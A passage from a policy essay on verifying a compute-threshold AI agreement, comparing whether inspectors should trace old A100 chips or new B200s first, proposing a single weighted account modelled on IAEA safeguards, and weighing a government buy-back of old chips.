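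This strategy makes most sense when chip production continues without tracking, or when the compute threshold is high. At a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a violator would need to hide about a tenth of the illustrative A100 stock and power a 100 MW site.

| Limit (FLOP) | A100s for a 90-day run | Share of one million | Site load (MW) | B200s for a 90-day run | Share of five million | Site load (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
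| 10^24 | 1,030 | 0.1% | 1 | 143 | 0.003% | 0.3 |
| 10^25 | 10,300 | 1% | 10 | 1,430 | 0.03% | 3.1 |
| 10^26 | 103,000 | 10% | 100 | 14,300 | 0.3% | 31 |

### The case for starting with the oldest

Finding most of the missing computing power doesn't prevent a violation if the rest is still enough for one. Suppose 5% of the B200s and 20% of the A100s are missing, which amounts to 175 minimum stocks of B200s and 19 of A100s. Inspectors who found every missing B200 would have accounted for 90% of the missing computing power, but a party holding the missing A100s could still complete 10^25 FLOP in under five days.

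The agreement becomes secure only when the total for all generations falls below one minimum stock. The date therefore depends on the slowest part of the work, which is probably tracing old chips. These are scattered among universities, small companies and resellers, they lack the newer security features, and their sales records get harder to reconstruct each year. If tracing them took two years and inspecting the new data centres took six months, finishing the new chips before starting on the old ones would delay completion from 24 months to 30. Scher and Thiergart include centralising and tracking existing chips among the measures that need an early start.

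Verifying old chips is also a finite task. Sampling a million declared A100s takes fewer than 300 checks at a limit of 10^25 FLOP, and a register of old chips needs few additions once it is complete. The work becomes more urgent as algorithms improve.

This order suits an agreement with a low threshold, especially if inspectors already track new chips from the factory. It would also be right if a first survey found that A100s were missing at more than 36 times the rate of B200s. But if new chips are still leaving factories untracked, delaying their verification would do more harm than good.

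### One account for all chips

A violator can also use a fixed order to predict which chips inspectors will neglect. If inspectors instead kept a single account for all chip generations, they would convert every missing chip into a fraction of a minimum stock, add up the fractions and work wherever a day's effort would reduce the total most. They would check five large sites missing a combined 10,000 B200s before 200 small sites missing a combined 50,000 A100s, since the large sites account for 7 minimum stocks and the small ones for 4.9. Once inspectors had resolved the large sites, the small ones would become the priority.

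The IAEA has moved in this direction. Its older criteria set the amount of checking by the type of site and material, but since the early 2000s it has written a separate plan for each country under its newer approach. Under full inspection agreements, its analysts map the technically plausible routes by which a country could acquire one significant quantity of nuclear material, without judging whether it intends to. They then concentrate inspections on the most important steps. For chips, the routes would include keeping old chips off the register, diverting new ones and misusing declared data centres.

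The account needs weights that all parties accept. If the weights were based on 16-bit speed, inspectors would check too many A100s and too few B200s. The total also overstates what a violator could do with chips of different ages in different places, because they would be hard to use together. Overstating the danger is safer than understating it, but it could lead to accusations against a party whose missing chips posed little danger.

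A single account covering every chip generation is the best basis for deciding which to verify first, because it applies the same test to each and shows when the work is finished. Most site inspections would probably go to Blackwell and Rubin chips at the start. Tracing A100s through old invoices needs different staff from inspecting a large data centre, so an inspectorate should begin both at once and put the older chips second only if the same people have to do both jobs.

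### Buying back old chips

Governments could avoid much of the tracing by taking old chips out of use. A million A100s equal about 320,000 H100s at 16 bits. Retiring them would remove 97 potential minimum stocks while giving up less than 2% of the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025.

Buying a million A100s at their original price of $10,000 to $15,000 each would cost $10 billion to $15 billion. A government could instead offer owners time on monitored new chips in exchange for their A100s. About 139,000 B200s match the 16-bit speed of a million A100s and draw about 300 MW instead of 975 MW, so the electricity savings would pay for part of the exchange. The B200s should stay in a few inspected data centres. If owners moved them to their own sites, the new chips would be as scattered as the old ones and could train twice as fast as the million A100s by using FP4.

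A party that is hiding chips would not sell them in a buy-back, but the buy-back would make hidden chips easier to recognise. If the parties also banned the use of A100s after a certain date, inspectors who found some running would not need to establish what the chips were being used for. The buy-back would also shrink the second-hand market, making it harder to assemble a stock unnoticed.

The price should be set carefully, because a generous offer encourages owners to come forward but also raises the value of every old chip, including those a dealer might otherwise have scrapped. Inspectors would have to record each chip's serial number and witness its destruction. If a registered chip disappeared without proof that it had been destroyed, they would have to count it as missing.
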